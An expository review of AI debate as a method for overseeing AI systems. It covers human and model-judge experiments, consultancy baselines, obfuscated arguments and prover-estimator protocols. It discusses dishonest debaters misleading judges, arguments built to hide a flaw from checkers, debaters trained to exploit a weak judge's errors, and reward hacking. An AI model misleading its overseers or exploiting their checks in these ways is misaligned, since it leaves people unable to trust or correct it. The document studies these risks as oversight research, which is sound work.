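Their first test used an image classifier instead of a person as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest player didn't have to commit to a particular false digit at the start. The players couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, and the later experiments suggest that this kind of guarantee matters a great deal.

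### Judges who could read the source

The first experiments with people found no benefit from showing opposing arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of some 5,000 words. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts. The judges, 194 online workers, had the full story on screen for only 90 seconds. They did better when they saw the excerpts from both sides, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement.

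These writers never answered each other, which could explain the result. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments, gave judges up to five minutes per judgement, and kept the better half of 32 candidates as judges. These judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with the story and the excerpts alone and 72.2% with both rounds of arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. Opposed write-ups didn't help Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers either, who could search the web.

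Judges who can read the source need an advocate less, and reading arguments takes time they could spend on the source. That may be why the excerpts helped and the arguments didn't.

### Judges who depended on the debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar stories but never showed them to the judge. Nineteen people, most of them student debaters, alternated between debating and judging. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software confirmed as genuine. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer, and chose when to end the debate.

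The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argues for a single answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. Consultants could write twice as much per turn, so the judge got as much text per round as in a debate. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. But the opponent has to notice it first, and in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side failed to use important evidence.

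Consultancy also left judges overconfident. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so saying 50% and stopping immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies, where they would have scored better on average by saying 50% without consulting anyone.

The comparison was not fully controlled, because the team started collecting debates in February 2023 but designed the consultancies only in June, and the participants changed over those months. Judges also learned the right answer after every session, whereas overseers usually don't.

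When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). An opponent adds little if the judge can already tell that the answer being defended is wrong.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested more persuasive models. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. The 21 human judges couldn't see the story either, but the software marked which quotations were genuine. On 47 questions, the judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges with no transcript scored 60%, but they answered a separate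 set of 24 questions, so the 28-point difference from debate is approximate.

Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. Combining several judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

Khan and colleagues also varied how strongly they selected for persuasiveness, using a model as the judge. The judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. In these debates, selection for persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one, although selection for approval usually makes outputs less trustworthy. Human judges also did worse with two weaker debating models than with GPT-4-Turbo, which fits this pattern.

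The quotations probably account for much of the benefit. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up an alternative story that the judge can't check. When they tested a model as the judge, it was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had also found that people were helped by excerpts from both sides but not by arguments. A developer could therefore have two models select quotations for opposite answers and show the judge only those. This would work best where a short passage can settle the question without anyone explaining what it implies.

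### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates usually had no strong beliefs beforehand, because the debates were about science-fiction stories they didn't know. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Irving and colleagues had worried about the opposite situation, in which one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes.

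*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) studied contested factual claims. Judges first recorded whether they thought a claim was true and how confident they were. They then either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate for three rounds or questioned a single GPT-4o consultant. The models had reference sources to cite. Judges could also draw on what they knew about the world, since the experiment didn't depend on a hidden story. The researchers concluded that debate helped judges assess the claims.

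In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of topics with 507 people in five experiments. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, of at most 100 words per turn, and no source was hidden from the judges.

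People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy showed no clear change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the two groups started ten points apart. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and at those sizes the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The evidence that debate improved on people's first answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worked better than consultancy.

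Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and the researchers say the benefit carried over. Their test gives p = 1.0 for this change, so the result doesn't support that conclusion. With weighted voting, accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

### What agreeing with the model would achieve

A judge who always agrees with a consultant is right 50% of the time, because the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer in half the cases. Real models usually choose their own answers and may be right much more often, which would make always agreeing with them a much stronger baseline.

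The first study by Recchia and colleagues used this baseline. They recruited 192 people to answer four two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban grammar. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was correct for exactly three of each person's four questions. Everyone gave a first guess, then talked freely with the model and gave a final probability. Before the conversation, half also read the model's arguments for both answers. Participants had no source text, only the model's output.

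People who read both arguments got 73% of answers right, compared with 69% for those who read no arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant. Copying the model's answers would have scored 75%. The group without arguments scored significantly below that, while the group with arguments did not score significantly below it.

People gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected roughly 100 of its 576 correct answers. At least some of the 72 right answers came from people's own scrutiny. In 40 cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. In another 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

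People who read both arguments were less inclined to follow the model, and they were more accurate than the other group when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The arguments also made people's probability estimates worse, raising their Brier score from 0.329 to 0.376. This score averages the squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Since these people were no less accurate, their confidence must have matched their accuracy less well.

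Michael and colleagues' results would also look different against a baseline in which consultants argued for the right answer more often. Judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest consultants, so they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones to average 74%. The table shows what would happen if those two rates stayed the same while the share of honest consultants rose.

| How often the consultant is right | Judge with a consultant | Copying the consultant | Judge with a debate |
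|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 50% | 84% |
| 75% | 81% | 75% | 84% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% | 84% |

Judges are more accurate with consultancy than with debate once the consultant is right about 86% of the time, but at that point copying the consultant's answer is more accurate than either. Copying the AI would also have beaten judging debates in Khan and colleagues' study, where a model that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly and people judging debates answered 88%. On Carro and colleagues' questions, GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time before it read any debate, while people were right 57.6% of the time after reading one.

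Copying the model's answer still gives no protection if the model is dishonest. Consultancy with a 50% chance of a wrong answer is designed to test this danger, and Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst case of RLHF. A fair evaluation of debate would therefore compare its overall accuracy with that of copying the model, to show whether debate improves ordinary work. It would also report accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong, to show whether debate protects against a model that has started to mislead.

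### A flaw that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always tell which half of Alice's claim was wrong, but debaters can't always find the error. In an obfuscated argument, a debater breaks a false conclusion into many smaller claims, one of which is wrong, and neither side can feasibly work out which.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Bob knows it isn't prime because fast tests can show this without finding its factors. Alice says it is prime. She divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. If Bob has to pick one claim to challenge, he has a 0.1% chance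 of picking the false one.

The judge can't fix this with a simple rule. If Alice wins whenever Bob fails to find the flaw, she can win with any false argument that is complicated enough. If Bob can win just by insisting that there is a flaw somewhere, he can defeat every long argument, including the true ones.

The 2018 debate proposal assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponentially large computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

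In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) took on hidden flaws directly. One model, the prover, still breaks the question down. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover splits the question into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how probable each claim is.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low.
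4. The two models repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge what is left.

In the example, the estimator can give each of Alice's 1,000 claims a 99.9% probability of being true, which is consistent with one of them being false. Alice could show that an estimate is badly wrong only by picking the false claim, which would expose the flaw in her own argument. The estimate for any other claim is off by only 0.1 percentage points. If Alice can't tell which claim is false either, she gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

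The same estimates can also defeat a true argument. Suppose the number is prime, and the estimator again gives each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. If it treats the claims as independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An honest prover can object only to the tiny error in each estimate, even though together these errors change the conclusion.

The guarantee therefore requires stability: small changes in the estimates must hardly change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs 600 of 1,000 claims to be true, and about 800 are. Lowering every estimate by 0.1 percentage points reduces the expected number of true claims by only one, so the conclusion still holds. A count of human answers can tolerate a few mistakes for the same reason. A claim that a program has no security hole looks much less stable, because a single unsafe line would refute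 it. It is an open question how many of the conclusions that matter for oversight have stable arguments.

These results are proofs about idealised debaters. In the tests with people by Parrish, Michael, Khan, Carro and their colleagues, judges read a short exchange in full, and no model divided a long argument into claims for an opponent to estimate. People may also make mistakes when they check the final claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for such mistakes in a different procedure, where a person questions a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A developer would have to measure both rates for each use.

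### When the judge is also a model

Developers can't pay people to judge every debate, so much of the research uses a weaker model as the judge. When Khan and colleagues tested model judges on stories the judges couldn't read, they were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no transcript. People did better under all three conditions. The model judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the order of the answers was switched, so the researchers limited the word count and ran each debate in both orders. Model judges tended to be overconfident, while people judging the same debates were underconfident.

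The advantage is less reliable when the judge has the same information as the debaters. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate, consultancy and direct answering across many tasks, with weak models as judges. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered directly unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Recchia and colleagues note that both studies found even this simple procedure hard to beat reliably.

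Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of the model judges that Carro and colleagues tested in 2026. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Pooling several model judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. One explanation is that these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left few mistakes for debate to correct and many right answers for a persuasive wrong argument to overturn. Carro and colleagues also cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

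How debaters are trained may matter more than the format the judge sees. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with double consultancy, where the judge reads two arguments from models trained separately as consultants. In a one-turn version, the debaters could not answer each other, so the judge saw the same format under both methods. Judges were equally accurate with both at first, but debate led to higher accuracy as training continued. Debaters apparently learned to write arguments that help the judge because they were trained against an opponent.

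Training debaters against a weak judge can also teach them to exploit its errors. Carro and colleagues report that this happened when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters against a weaker model judge, although the training improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning. They also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing what the developer wanted. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise treats debate as a source of rewards for training. It also describes earlier tests of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system. Success fell in all four games as the system grew stronger.
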